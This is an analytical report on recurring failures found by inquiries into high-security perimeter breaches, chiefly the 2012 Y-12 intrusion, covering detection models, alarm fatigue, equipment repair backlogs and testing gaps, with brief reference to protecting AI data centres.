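# Recurring failure patterns in investigations of high-security perimeter breaches

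## How a guarded perimeter works and which inquiries are compared

Fences, sensors, cameras and guards protect nuclear plants, military bases and large electrical substations. When somebody gets through, an official body usually investigates and publishes at least part of its findings. Early on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, broke into the Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States processes and stores uranium for its nuclear weapons. They cut through three fences and reached the building that stores the highly enriched uranium. They hung banners, splashed blood and painted messages on the building, as members of Congress recounted in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *DOE's Nuclear Weapons Complex* (2013), the record of a September 2012 hearing. No guard saw them until they had cut the third fence, according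 to the US Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). The site planned to spend about 150 million dollars on security that fiscal year.

The watchdog blamed several faults, including a poor response to alarms, broken cameras and confused lines of responsibility. Inquiries into other breaches list similar faults. It is harder to say whether they would matter as much at an AI compute site, meaning a data center that trains or runs advanced AI models. The thing worth stealing there is a file containing the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let whoever holds them run the model. The answer depends on how each fault affects a perimeter. A broken camera and a slow patrol can both let an intruder succeed, but at different points in the intrusion, and fixing one does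 not fix the other.

### From the sensor to the guards

Engineers call the fences, sensors, guards and procedures together a physical protection system. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) divides its work into detection, delay and response in a 2021 design handbook. Detection combines sensing and assessment, which fail for different reasons, so in practice the chain has four links: sensing, assessment, delay and response.

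The process usually starts with a sensor, which may be a microwave or infrared beam across a strip of cleared ground or a device on the fence. When something disturbs the sensor, it sends a signal to a central alarm station. A guard's report or a check at a gate can also start the process. The sensor's signal does not show who or what caused it. A nuisance alarm has a real but harmless cause, such as an animal or the wind, while a false alarm has no outside cause and usually comes from an equipment fault. Usage varies. The IAEA counts false alarms as one kind of nuisance alarm, and the watchdog at Y-12 wrote of "false alarms" without distinguishing them from nuisance alarms.

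Somebody then has to find out what caused the alarm, by looking through a camera or by going to the spot. This is assessment, and in the IAEA's definition detection is complete only when it is done. The reason is practical. Guards do not set out in force against a signal that may be a deer, so until someone has judged the alarm genuine, the site is no closer to stopping anybody. The IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities*, a guide from July 2025, puts this as a product:

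$$P_D = P_S \times P_A$$

The probability of detection is $P_D = P_S \times P_A$, where $P_S$ is the probability that the sensor registers the intruder and $P_A$ is the probability that the operator then assesses the alarm correctly. If the sensor registers 95% of intruders and the operator correctly assesses 40% of the resulting alarms, the probability of detection is 38%. A perfect sensor would raise it only to 40%, so nearly all the room for improvement is in the operator's assessment.

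At Y-12, for example, the alarms went off and a camera captured the trespassers as they breached the barriers, but the officer operating the camera did not notice them. Under the IAEA's definition, this did not yet count as detection.

The word "detection" is ambiguous for the same reason. Slides by Sandia National Laboratories (2024), the American weapons laboratory that has long designed and taught these systems, use it only for the sensor's part and list assessment separately. A high probability of detection can therefore mean only that a site's sensors work. Something similar happened after the Y-12 break-in. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency in charge of the site, cited a May 2012 test that had found a high probability of detecting intruders. The DOE Office of Inspector General did not dispute the result but replied that the test had covered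 only the alarm system.

Delay is the time an intruder loses to fences, walls, locks and distance. An intruder can eventually get through any barrier, so barriers serve to hold the intruder up while the guards travel. Only delay after detection helps, because the guards do not set out until someone alerts them. If an intruder spends ten minutes on an outer wall that has no sensor, the guards gain no time.

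Response is the last link. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), a chapter from a training course, divides it into interruption and neutralization. Interruption means that guards arrive before the intruder has finished, and in large enough numbers to force the intruder to stop and deal with them. Neutralization means that the intruder then surrenders, flees, or is captured or killed. A single officer in a patrol car may achieve neither, so response time should be measured until enough guards have arrived, not just the first.

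### Timely detection

A single rule connects these links. After the first detection, the site must respond in less time than the intruder still needs to finish. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of Sandia slides, presents this rule as a comparison of two timelines and illustrates three ways a site can fail to meet it. The alarm can come too late, the barriers behind it can be too weak, or the guards can be too slow. In each case, the guards arrive after the intruder has finished.

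Aragon and the IAEA start the clock at the first alarm and count assessment as part of the response time. One can also start it at the assessed alarm, counting only the time until enough guards arrive and the delay the intruder still faces. The result is the same because this subtracts the assessment time from both the response time and the delay. The second method shows more clearly that slow assessment uses up delay the site has already paid for.

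Somewhere on every route to the target lies the last sensor that can still raise the alarm in time. Engineers call it the critical detection point. Sensors beyond it may help to identify the intruder or to begin a pursuit, but they cannot help the guards get there before the deed is done. The IAEA handbook turns this into a formula for the probability of interruption, $P_I$. If a route has $K$ chances to detect the intruder at or before the critical detection point, and the $i$-th of them succeeds with probability $P_{D_i}$, then

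$$P_I = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{K} (1 - P_{D_i})$$

The chance of detecting an intruder in time is one minus the product of the chances of missing the intruder at each sensor that leaves the guards enough time to respond. Two such sensors, each with a 50% chance of detection, give a combined chance of 75%. A third sensor on the vault door, however good, adds nothing if guards who set out only when it triggers cannot reach the vault in time.

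The formula multiplies the misses, which assumes that they are independent. This matters for reading the inquiries because misses in a real alarm station often aren't independent, and several layers on a site plan can then work as only one. If the same tired operator looks at the same poor camera picture for both alarms, and misses the second for the same reason he missed the first, the second chance adds nothing and the 75% falls back to 50%.

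Arriving in time does not finish the job, so the usual approximation multiplies once more:

$$P_E = P_I \times P_N$$

$P_E$ is the probability that the system as a whole stops the intruder, and $P_N$ is the probability that the guards overcome the intruder once they have interrupted him in time. A 75% chance of interruption and an 80% chance of winning the encounter give a 60% chance of stopping the intruder. If either factor is near zero, the product is too, so guards who win every exercise add very little protection at a site where they never arrive in time. Sandia's course rates a whole facility by its worst route, on the principle that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link.

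The product of $P_I$ and $P_N$ should be taken less seriously than its notation suggests. The slides that accompany the Sandia chapter describe multiplying a $P_I$ from a timing model by a $P_N$ from a crude model of numbers and weapons, and label this shortcut "now-discredited". The course kept it because proper simulation was impractical in a classroom. Working analysts were supposed to develop the route into a detailed attack scenario and simulate that. The IAEA's 2021 handbook still sets out the product, but cautions that the calculation typically starts the fight at the critical detection point, which tends to lie at or near the target, and that it is often unrealistic to assume nobody would have noticed the intruder earlier. The handbook also warns that a sensor has no fixed probability of detection, whatever its manufacturer may claim, because performance changes with weather, installation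 and age.

The product is therefore a poor forecast, but it is still a good way to sort faults. A broken camera lowers $P_A$, and through it $P_I$. An absent barrier moves the critical detection point outward, so fewer sensors count. Badly trained guards lower $P_N$. The product applies to an outsider who crosses the layers one after another. An insider with access, authority and knowledge can bypass some of them, and both Sandia and the IAEA analyze that case with separate methods.

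### Denial and containment

What counts as "in time" depends on whether the site aims for denial, which means keeping the intruder from the target, or containment, which means keeping the intruder from leaving with it. The American military design handbook *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, which calls these aims preventing ingress and preventing egress, suggests denial for arms, ammunition and explosives, partly because an intruder who reaches them gains an advantage over the guards. For ordinary property, where the concern is theft rather than sabotage, it allows the designer to count the time the intruder needs to get out as well as the time needed to get in.

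Counting the exit gives the guards more time, because a thief must also get past the doors and fences on the way out. It also gives the analyst more routes to check. The IAEA's textbook facility has two ways through the outer layer and four through the inner one, which makes eight routes to the target. Sandia National Laboratories point out that counting the exit squares that number, giving 64 round trips. They also mention a more cautious goal for theft, which is to interrupt the thief before the target leaves its place. That goal ignores the exit.

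Containment does not protect against sabotage, because a saboteur only needs to reach the target. This makes the Y-12 breach hard to classify. The activists reached the outer wall of the uranium building. A thief at that point would still have had to get into the building and then escape from the site, but someone who wanted to damage the building from outside would already have reached the target.

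American rules for nuclear material long reserved denial for cases where access alone was an unacceptable risk, and used containment where the main fear was that someone would remove the material. Those rules are changing. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026), an order dated 5 August 2026, moves the department to what it calls risk-based security operations, which match money and personnel to the risk to each mission. The older wording may no longer describe what an American site has to do, but the distinction between denial and containment still applies at any site with material that could be stolen.

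### The cases

The cases compared come from nuclear plants, military bases and infrastructure sites. The last two rows, the White House and the Louvre, fall outside these three classes and serve only to check whether the same faults occur elsewhere.

| Site | Date | Intruders | Investigating body | Withheld from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12, Tennessee | 28 July 2012 | Three peace activists | DOE Office of Inspector General | Further details, which went to management only |
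| Camp Bastion, Afghanistan | 14 September 2012 | Taliban fighters | US Central Command; House of Commons Defence Committee | Redacted passages |
| Metcalf substation, California | April 2013; August 2014 | Unidentified gunmen; burglars | FBI and local police; the operator, Pacific Gas and Electric | Criminal case files |
| French nuclear plants | Several entries, 2011 to 2017 | Greenpeace activists | National Assembly commission of inquiry | Matters under defense secrecy |
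| Manda Bay, Kenya | 5 January 2020 | Al-Shabaab fighters | US Africa Command, then a second US military review | Classified passages |
| Joint Base Andrews, Maryland | 4 February 2021 | One man, unarmed | Air Force Inspector General | Redacted passages |
| RAF Brize Norton, England | 20 June 2025 | Palestine Action activists | Police; Ministry of Defence | Details of the security review |
| White House, Washington | 19 September 2014 | One man with a knife | Department of Homeland Security | Most of the review beyond its executive summary |
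| Louvre, Paris | 19 October 2025 | Jewel thieves | Culture ministry inspectorate | Details of the museum's security |

The last column is coarse because investigating bodies rarely describe what they withhold. At Y-12, the inspector general gave management additional detailed information but left it out of the public report for security reasons. The most useful facts about a weakness are also the most dangerous to publish, so the published faults probably lean toward those that are safe to mention, such as bad management and late repairs.

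The rows also cover different kinds of event. At Metcalf in 2013, the gunmen shot at transformers from outside the fence, so no barrier delayed them and the chain above barely applies. The burglary at the same substation sixteen months later was an ordinary break-in. Camp Bastion and Manda Bay were armed assaults on overseas bases, where the attackers expected a fight. The investigators had different jobs too, since detectives look for suspects, a military command looks for the officers responsible, and a parliamentary commission is likely to have a view on policy. When bodies this different report the same fault, that is some evidence the fault is real, though later investigators will also have read the earlier reports and known what to look for.

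### Limits of inquiries as evidence

Inquiries follow only breaches that somebody noticed. The table therefore can't be used to estimate how often intruders got in, took or copied something, and left without a trace. A lack of reported breaches is also weak evidence that a site is secure. The IAEA warns against treating the absence of challenges to a security system as proof that it deters intruders.

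The known breaches are also an unusual sample because many of the intruders wanted publicity, as they did at Y-12, the French plants and Brize Norton, three of the seven main rows. Such intruders tend to wait for the guards, although the Brize Norton activists got away and released their own video. Waiting makes the breach easy to reconstruct but leaves $P_N$ almost untested. The first officer on the scene at Y-12 told the inspectors that he noticed the trespassers only when they walked up to his vehicle and "surrendered". The inquiry had no means of finding out how the same site would have performed against people in a hurry to finish and leave.

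Hindsight is a subtler problem. Investigators start from the breach and work backwards, so every fault they find looks like a cause. The DOE Office of Inspector General judged that the site would likely have detected the trespassers as soon as they entered the security zone around the building if one feature of a security device had been working. It also thought that a barrier the builders had left out would have complicated, delayed or perhaps prevented the intrusion. Both judgments are plausible, but the one about delay is stronger because a barrier slows people down whether or not anyone is paying attention. The one about detection is weaker because an officer had a picture of the intruders on his screen and missed them, so one more working feature might not have changed the outcome.

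The most serious gap is the lack of a comparison group. An inquiry shows which faults were present at a site that was breached, but a security manager wants to know how likely a breach is at a site with a particular fault. Estimating that requires figures from sites that have the same fault and have had no break-in. If nine in ten high-security sites had a backlog of broken cameras, investigators would find broken cameras after almost every breach, and the finding would not help explain why those sites were breached and others were not.

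The Y-12 report begins to make such a comparison. It notes that the Pantex Plant in Texas, which also handles nuclear weapons and material, had classified its cameras as critical equipment, while Y-12 had not. NNSA headquarters officials also told the inspectors that similar sites appeared to repair critical equipment within 24 hours. If so, Y-12's backlog was unusual, and there is a stronger case for blaming it. But the inspectors did not verify the claim because they were working fast. Their report is dated 29 August, 32 days after the break-in.

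Independent testing comes closer to filling the gap, since testers can visit sites that nobody has attacked. At the House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing, Representative Cliff Stearns described a case his subcommittee had investigated in 2008. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a weapons laboratory in California, had given its own physical security passing marks, and the federal managers on the site had agreed. The Energy Department's independent oversight office then ran its own test and found that the laboratory deserved the lowest possible rating for both the performance of its protective force (the armed guards) and the physical protection of classified material. Livermore does not appear in the table because a test, rather than an intruder, exposed these faults.

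## Alarms ignored because most of them are false

A fence sensor raises an alarm when a physical reading, such as the fence's vibration, crosses a threshold. Both climbers and strong gusts shake fences. Inspector General Gregory Friedman told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in September 2012 that the usual causes of alarms at Y-12 were "critters and squirrels and other things". Representative Cory Gardner described a visit to F. E. Warren Air Force Base, whose crews guard nuclear missiles on the Colorado plains. Tumbleweeds, wildlife, wind and snowdrifts set off alarms there several times a day.

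A site must choose how strong a disturbance has to be before a sensor raises an alarm. Intruders differ in how much they disturb a sensor, and the faintest disturbances they cause look like ordinary wind. Lowering the threshold enough to catch those intruders also produces more false alarms from wind and animals, while raising it to reduce false alarms means missing more intruders. As long as harmless disturbances overlap with those an intruder makes, adjusting the threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

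### The arithmetic of rare intrusions

Take an imaginary site with 100 nuisance alarms a day and one real intrusion in ten years, where the sensors have a 90% chance of registering the intruder. Over the ten years the operators receive about 365,000 nuisance alarms and, on average, 0.9 real ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.9}{365{,}000 + 0.9} \approx \frac{1}{400{,}000}$$

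An operator who dismissed every alarm without checking it would almost never be wrong. Even a sensor that detected every intrusion would raise the chance that a given alarm is real only to one in 365,000. Cutting nuisance alarms to ten a day would raise it to about one in 40,000, a large improvement that still gives the operator no reason to expect the next alarm to be real.

Checking 100 alarms a day takes five hours at three minutes each. The alarms also don't arrive evenly. If a storm produces 50 of them in two hours, a lone operator has 150 minutes of work to do in 120. By the end of the storm, a new alarm waits about half an hour to be checked, which gives an intruder that long to act before anyone responds.

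However, the one-in-400,000 figure treats each alarm separately, which is a poor way to run an alarm station because someone walking toward a building trips sensors one after another. Suppose the site has 50 zones, each with two nuisance alarms a day. After any alarm, the chance that a particular neighboring zone also has a nuisance alarm within five minutes is about 0.7%. A run of three along a given path then happens by coincidence roughly 18 times in ten years. A real intruder has a $0.9^3$, or 73%, chance of producing the same run, so about one such run in 25 is real.

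That estimate is too generous, because a deer can also walk from one zone to the next and a squall can hit several zones at once. But even if it is wrong by a factor of 100, a run of alarms is still more than 100 times as likely to be real as a single alarm. A site can reasonably assume that a single alarm is probably false, as long as it treats a run differently.

### What the officers at Y-12 did

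The alarms at Y-12 went off in succession. B&W Y-12, the company that managed the site, told the government in a 102-page report that the multiple alarms "suggested a pathway was being followed", according to the Times Free Press, which added that protocol called for a patrol to go to the point of the break-in. B&W had a motive to stress what the guards should have noticed, because it was fighting to keep its contract and the guards worked for a different company. But the Energy Department's deputy secretary, Daniel Poneman, made much the same point at the September hearing, saying that multiple sensors going off should have brought guards immediately.

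The DOE Office of Inspector General found that officers knew at once that several alarms had gone off at the uranium building, yet nobody promptly sent an officer to assess them. The officer who missed the intruders on his screen was posted inside the building, next to the point of entry, using a camera he could swivel and zoom. Policy allowed such cameras for assessment only when locked in position, but protective force officials told the inspectors they had thought an unlocked one was acceptable. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking through the gun port or the viewing glass.

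Only the second of these two failures was an ignored alarm. The first officer did look, but he did it badly, and a broken fixed camera had left him without the proper tool. The second officer could have checked in seconds through the window beside him but did not. If nuisance alarms had made anyone less responsive that night, his behavior is the best evidence of it.

The evidence that false alarms had made the Y-12 guards complacent is suggestive but rather thin. A senior NNSA official told the inspectors that false alarms, together with overuse of compensatory measures, "may have led to complacency" among the guards. Friedman told Congress that the guards were "somewhat from my point of view numb" to the alarms. A separate internal review from September 2012 listed high false alarm rates among the causes of the breach, alongside camera outages and the guards' poor response, according to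 ExchangeMonitor's *HSS Report Reveals Details About Y-12 Security Breach* (2014), which relied on a heavily redacted copy. Later accounts were less cautious. The Center for Public Integrity's *Audit shows security gaps persist at nuclear weapons complex* said investigations had concluded that the operators "had been schooled to ignore" their sensors. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, a commentary by the watchdog group POGO, said the alarms were routinely false and the cameras broken, "so the alarms were ignored". Complacency is the most likely explanation, but it remains an inference because the inspectors did not report why the officer silenced his alarm.

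Gardner's missile crews are a partial counterexample. Tumbleweeds and drifts set off their alarms too, but by his account they knew where to look and verified each one. The crews were probably on their best behavior for a visiting congressman, and "multiple times a day" may have been far fewer alarms than Y-12 had. Still, his account suggests that nuisance alarms don't have to make guards indifferent if the number is manageable and the cameras work.

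### How many alarms Y-12 had

The public record has little information on Y-12's actual false alarm rate. Friedman spoke of "a huge number". Representative Marsha Blackburn mentioned "200 false alarms" at the same hearing, but she didn't say over what period, and no witness confirmed the figure. Two hundred a day would be overwhelming, but 200 a year would be fewer than Gardner's crews had. At a second hearing, in March 2013, the subcommittee's chairman, Tim Murphy, referred only to "chronic false alarms" (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, *DOE Management and Oversight of Its Nuclear Weapons Complex*, 2013).

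The only real measurement is in the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Security Improvements at the Y-12 National Security Complex* (2015), an audit of the site's new alarm system. The audit covers 27 months of alarm data, from May 2012 to July 2014. False and nuisance alarms, counted together, averaged more than 35% of the alarms that operators received, assessed and closed each month.

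A 35% share of false alarms looks low for a site notorious for them, probably because Y-12 logged other harmless alarms separately. The other 65% can hardly have been intruders, and alarm systems also register doors opened for authorized work, equipment tests and maintenance. Operators still have to deal with these alarms, which also lead them to expect the next one to be harmless. The figure is a share without a count, so it could describe 50 alarms or 5,000. It also averages over the months before and after the site's repairs, so it doesn't show the rate on the night of the break-in.

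The missing counts make the site's claims of improvement hard to judge. Within seven weeks of the break-in, Poneman told Congress that false and nuisance alarms "have been greatly reduced". Huotari (2013) reported in *Y-12 security update outlines improvements since July 28 intrusion* that the site's own May 2013 update claimed "a significant reduction". A guest column, Oak Ridge Today's *Y-12 wants to have best security in nation's nuclear weapons enterprise* (2013), said the rates had "improved dramatically" by August. Two years later, the auditors warned of "prolonged high rates of nuisance alarms". Both sides may be right, because a rate can fall a long way and still be too high. But without numbers, the claims of dramatic improvement are weak evidence, especially because they came from the people responsible for the alarm rates.

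### The system that was supposed to help

Y-12's new alarm system, Argus, became fully operational in May 2012, less than three months before the activists broke in. Argus came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and combines alarm monitoring and access control. The agency told Schneider (2014), in *At Oak Ridge*, that Argus received all the alarms that night, so the failure occurred after the signals reached the alarm station.

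The original plan covered everything from the operators' screens to the sensors outside. To save money, NNSA cut the sensors and their wiring cabinets from the project. Y-12 therefore connected a more sensitive system to old equipment, and false and nuisance alarms rose by nearly 25% when the system was introduced. This was the same threshold problem, made worse by the cuts. At the imaginary site above, the same rise would mean 125 nuisance alarms a day instead of 100, and more than six hours of assessment instead of five. Operators at Y-12 told the auditors that the alarms repeatedly distracted them from their work. NNSA accepted that the old sensors were causing the problem.

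The screens also made each alarm harder to judge. The site maps in Argus showed parking lots and other clutter, and their location labels differed from those in the old system. B&W described the display as text-heavy and "somewhat busy", while the old system had a touch screen that people generally found easier to understand. The operator on duty during the break-in knew the old system and was still adjusting to the new one, and nobody had updated the instructions for responding to alarms. B&W was again defending itself, but the auditors independently found that the maps slowed operators' responses.

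Users raised concerns before the system went live, as early as June 2011. By September they had listed almost 150 discrepancies, and a month later almost 200, of which they rated 36 as critical to the system's functioning. The project manager put them off until after the switch, and security officials were asked not to raise them at the daily project meetings. Management later told the auditors that nobody had raised these issues before the system went live, but the auditors had evidence to the contrary.

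The project finished in 2013 on schedule and within budget, and it met all its formal requirements. Those requirements did not include reducing the operators' nuisance alarms, either because nobody had written such a requirement or because it had been cut. A consultant's review, which cost nearly $1.3 million, found that much of the system needed reengineering, and one estimate put the full cost of meeting the site's security needs at about $300 million. NNSA told the auditors that the true cost of completing Argus was unknown.

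### The silenced alarm at the White House

On 19 September 2014, Omar Gonzalez climbed the White House fence and got farther through the Secret Service's defenses than any fence jumper before him, according to the DHS Office of Inspector General (2016). Early press reports claimed that somebody had muted an alarm box meant to warn officers inside, which sounds like the clearest case of alarm fatigue among these breaches.

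The official finding is close to the rumor but gives a different motive. A detection system installed about a year earlier detected Gonzalez but made no sound, because the Secret Service had removed its audible alert to "minimize panic and disruption in the White House", as Federal Times reported from the inspector general's review. Frequent nuisance alarms would be an obvious source of disruption, but they aren't part of the stated reason, and a genuine alarm can also disrupt a house full of staff and visitors. The case therefore doesn't establish that false alarms led the Secret Service to silence the system.

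The silence was only part of the explanation. In its earlier summary, the Department of Homeland Security blamed a lack of training, communication failures and staff shortages, according to International Business Times' *Secret Service Flaws Like Lack Of Training, Technical Missteps, Facilitated White House*. At Y-12, an individual officer silenced an alarm in the moment, but at the White House the organization made that choice for everybody well in advance, so even an alert officer inside would have heard nothing.

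### Experiments on rare targets and unreliable alarms

Experiments can test whether rarity itself makes people miss things, which an inquiry into one night at one site cannot. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in pictures made to resemble luggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in 100 did. When tools were rare, the volunteers also gave up sooner on pictures where they saw nothing, which is sensible if almost no pictures contain a tool.

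Fleck and Mitroff (2007) challenged this in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*. They suspected that many of the misses were slips of the hand by people in the habit of pressing "no". When they let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) used harder pictures, closer to real luggage, and found that people still missed rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Both sides are probably partly right. Some operators who close a real alarm will realize their mistake a second later, so an easy way to undo it is useful, but it won't help those who never notice.

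The effect seems to get much worse at still lower frequencies. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) used data from a phone game in which players screen luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. They were playing for fun, and an armed guard has more reason to pay attention. But an item in one in 1,000 bags is still hundreds of times more common than a real intrusion at the imaginary site.

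These experiments tested how people look at pictures, while Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) studied the earlier decision of whether to respond to an alarm at all. They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. For example, those who had learned that a quarter of the alarms were real responded to about a quarter of them. This is a bad strategy if missing a real alarm could cause serious harm, and it would be catastrophic if only one alarm in 400,000 were real.

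The best evidence that frequent false alarms don't always lead people to neglect true ones comes from a field study. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined about 500 collision warnings at five American control centers. A little under half were false, but they found no sign that these had led controllers to neglect the true ones. Controllers watch the traffic anyway and often know about a conflict before the warning sounds, while an alarm operator at a fence does not. More than half of the controllers' warnings were also genuine, whereas an alarm operator can go a whole career without a real alarm. The study is a good reason to doubt that every false alarm rate breeds neglect, but it is little help in judging the effect of false alarms on perimeter security.

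### Remedies

Sites can reduce nuisance alarms without weakening detection by removing the causes, such as overgrown vegetation or faulty sensors. NNSA told the auditors that it was replacing the sensors with the worst records. Y-12 also planned to shorten its high-security perimeter, which would leave fewer sensors and less ground for animals to cross. These remedies require knowing which sensors cause the trouble. A later audit by the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that the Hanford Site, another of the department's sites, could improve how it collected and analyzed its false and nuisance alarm rates.

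A more tempting fix is to install a second kind of sensor and raise an alarm only when both are triggered. If each detects 90% of intruders and they fail independently, together they detect $0.9 \times 0.9$, or 81%. In exchange, nuisance alarms can fall sharply. If each set of sensors gives 100 nuisance alarms a day across the 50 zones, and both sensors in the same zone must be triggered within ten seconds of each other, chance coincidences cause an alarm about once every three weeks.

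In practice, a storm can shake a fence and disturb a beam at the same moment. If 5% of the disturbances affect both sensors, the site still has about five nuisance alarms a day, nearly all of them from these shared causes. So the two sensors should respond to different physical effects, and someone should test them together in bad weather.

The effect of losing 9 percentage points depends on how well the operators assess the alarms. With one sensor and operators who correctly assess 40% of real alarms, the site detects $0.9 \times 0.4$, or 36% of intruders. If the quieter system raises correct assessment to 80%, the site detects $0.81 \times 0.8$, or about 65%. The break-even point is just over 44%, so a modest improvement in attention offsets the weaker sensing. But that improvement is an assumption until someone measures it. If operators still assess only 40% of real alarms correctly, detection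 falls to about 32%.

Automated video assessment involves a similar trade-off. Software examines the camera picture after an alarm and dismisses the alarm if it finds no person. If it removes 95% of nuisance alarms and wrongly dismisses 5% of real ones, operators get five alarms a day instead of 100, but detection before human assessment falls from 90% to 85.5%. The odds that an alarm is real improve to about one in 21,000, so operators have far less work but still little reason to expect an intruder.

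A vendor can measure how many nuisance alarms its software removes by leaving it running for a week, but measuring how many intruders it dismisses takes many staged intrusions. A tester needs 59 in a row without a miss to be 95% confident that the software misses fewer than 5%, and that result covers only the conditions of the test. Fog and darkness degrade the picture for both software and people, so a person checking the same picture may not catch what the software missed. A buyer should give little weight to a figure for alarms removed unless an independent tester has also counted the missed intruders.

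Staged intrusions also make real-looking alarms less rare. In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of frequent targets with feedback (*Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, 2007). At the imaginary site, one unannounced test per eight-hour shift would mean that a person caused about one alarm in 34. NNSA's head, Thomas D'Agostino, told Congress in 2012 that Y-12 had run perimeter checks about once a week before the break-in. At 100 nuisance alarms a day, a weekly check would account for about one alarm in 700. D'Agostino acknowledged that the difficulty was running checks that the contractor wasn't already prepared for.

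## Broken equipment and stopgaps that became permanent

An operator can check most alarms quickly if a working camera covers the spot. The DOE Office of Inspector General found that the fixed camera covering the area where activists broke into Y-12 had been out of service for about six months. Contractor managers and federal officials knew of a substantial backlog of broken or degraded security equipment and received a list of it every day. The camera stayed broken mainly because of how the site ranked its repairs.

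### Six months of waiting

B&W Y-12 classed its cameras as "security significant" instead of "critical", so their repair could wait. The Department of Energy required work on critical equipment to begin within 24 hours. At the September 2012 hearing of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, Representative Lee Terry argued that cameras are as critical as sensors. Poneman agreed and conceded that the site had not treated them that way. He said the contractor would have proposed the rating and federal overseers would have allowed it to continue.

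A higher rating might not have been enough. NNSA's policy set no repair times. A senior contractor official told the inspectors that the site was supposed to repair critical items within 5 to 10 days, but the inspectors could find no such rule, and the official later conceded that the times were only a goal. The department's 24-hour rule covered only the start of the work, so a technician who opened the camera on the first day and then waited three months for a part would have complied.

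The repairs were quick. The site reclassified the cameras as critical within a day of the break-in, and less than two weeks later an NNSA official said they were working again, according to Huotari (2012), in *Y-12 cameras weren’t working, guards failed to react, federal letter says*. Glenn Podonsky, the department's chief of health, safety and security, told Congress his inspectors had learned that one broken camera had an internal fault that took 24 hours to fix, and another had a tripped circuit breaker that only needed to be switched back on. If either was the camera at the point of entry, it spent nearly all of its six months out of service waiting for someone to repair it.

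The story about the breaker is uncertain. Podonsky was repeating what his inspectors had told him, and Friedman said at the same hearing that he expected a closer look to reveal more than a breaker. FYI's *Tough Questions on Weapons Lab Security Breach at House Hearing* (2012), a summary from the American Institute of Physics, reported the story as an established finding. If the inspectors were right, a shortage of technicians is a poor excuse for leaving that camera broken, since the repair took almost no time.

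The backlog as a whole did reflect a real shortage of maintenance workers. The workers who maintained the old equipment also had to install an $85 million security upgrade, and the inspectors heard that staffing had not increased to match. With the same workforce, rating every camera critical would mostly have changed the order of repairs. A more manageable rule is to have a technician look at every fault within a day, even if the repair has to wait. This at least separates quick fixes, such as tripped breakers, from cameras that need parts.

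### What slow repairs do to 50 cameras

Availability is the share of the time that a device works. If $U$ is the average uptime between failures and $R$ is the average time from a failure until the device works again, then

$$A = \frac{U}{U + R}$$

For cameras that run for a year between failures and fail independently, the repair time makes this difference at a site with 50 of them:

| Average repair time | Availability | Average number of cameras out | Chance that all 50 work |
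|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 99.7% | 0.14 | 87% |
| 10 days | 97.3% | 1.3 | 26% |
| 180 days | 67.0% | 16.5 | Practically zero |

The cameras are equally reliable in all three rows. The site that is slowest to make repairs does about a third fewer of them a year, because a broken camera cannot fail again until it is fixed, but a third of its cameras are out of service at any time.

The 67% is not an estimate for Y-12, whose average repair time isn't public. A site that usually repairs equipment in ten days can still have one camera out for six months. Suppose 19 failures in 20 take ten days to repair and the other takes 180. The average repair time is 18.5 days and availability is about 95%, but the rare long outages account for almost half of the lost time, and a manager who sees only the average will miss them.

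Retired Major General Donald Alston was one of three outside experts who advised the energy secretary after the break-in. In written answers printed in the House Committee on Armed Services' *Nuclear Security* (2013), he listed prolonged equipment outages and extended compensatory measures among the things senior officials should watch.

Sites need to replace cameras that break often, even if they can repair them quickly. One of the cameras that Y-12 fixed after the break-in malfunctioned again within days, and a gate at Joint Base Andrews also failed again after a reported fault. A camera that breaks every 30 days and takes a day to repair is available 96.8% of the time, slightly less than a reliable camera that waits ten days for a technician.

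### Faults that testing missed

The repair time in the formula starts when the device fails, which may be long before anyone notices. Y-12's testers checked only whether a device was sending a feed, not whether all its features worked. A camera that is out of focus or pointed the wrong way would pass such a test.

The inspectors did not say publicly which feature had failed on the device near the uranium building. Neither the security staff nor the maintenance staff could tell them how long it had been broken.

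If a site tests every feature once every 90 days, a hidden fault goes unnoticed for 45 days on average. With one more day for the repair, availability falls to 89%, which leaves five or six of the 50 cameras not fully working. Weekly tests raise it back to almost 99%. Frequent testing therefore matters far more for hidden faults than a 24-hour repair rule, which has no effect until somebody knows about the fault. If the tests never cover a feature, a fault in it can last until an intruder exposes it.

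The department had once required better tests in a 1993 guide, which said sites had to test basic alarm components at least once a week by simulating an intrusion. Brigadier General Sandra Finan, who reviewed NNSA's security organization after the break-in, recommended the guide to the House Committee on Armed Services as a good baseline. If the tester also asks the operator to describe what is on the screen, one walk through the zone checks the sensor, the camera and the operator. Norman Augustine, another outside expert, complained that testers too often checked whether equipment met its design criteria instead of whether it was "operationally effective".

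### Lists that nobody put together

Although broken equipment was listed daily, neither the contractor nor the federal officials assessed whether the outages together weakened a whole area or building. The contractor also had not analyzed how the growing backlog affected the site's security. D'Agostino told Congress that the reports had contained indicators but that, when there are too many, "the real indicator gets lost in the noise". His managers had much the same problem as the alarm operators. On a list of 40 faults sorted by date, for example, it is easy to overlook that three affect the same short stretch of fence.

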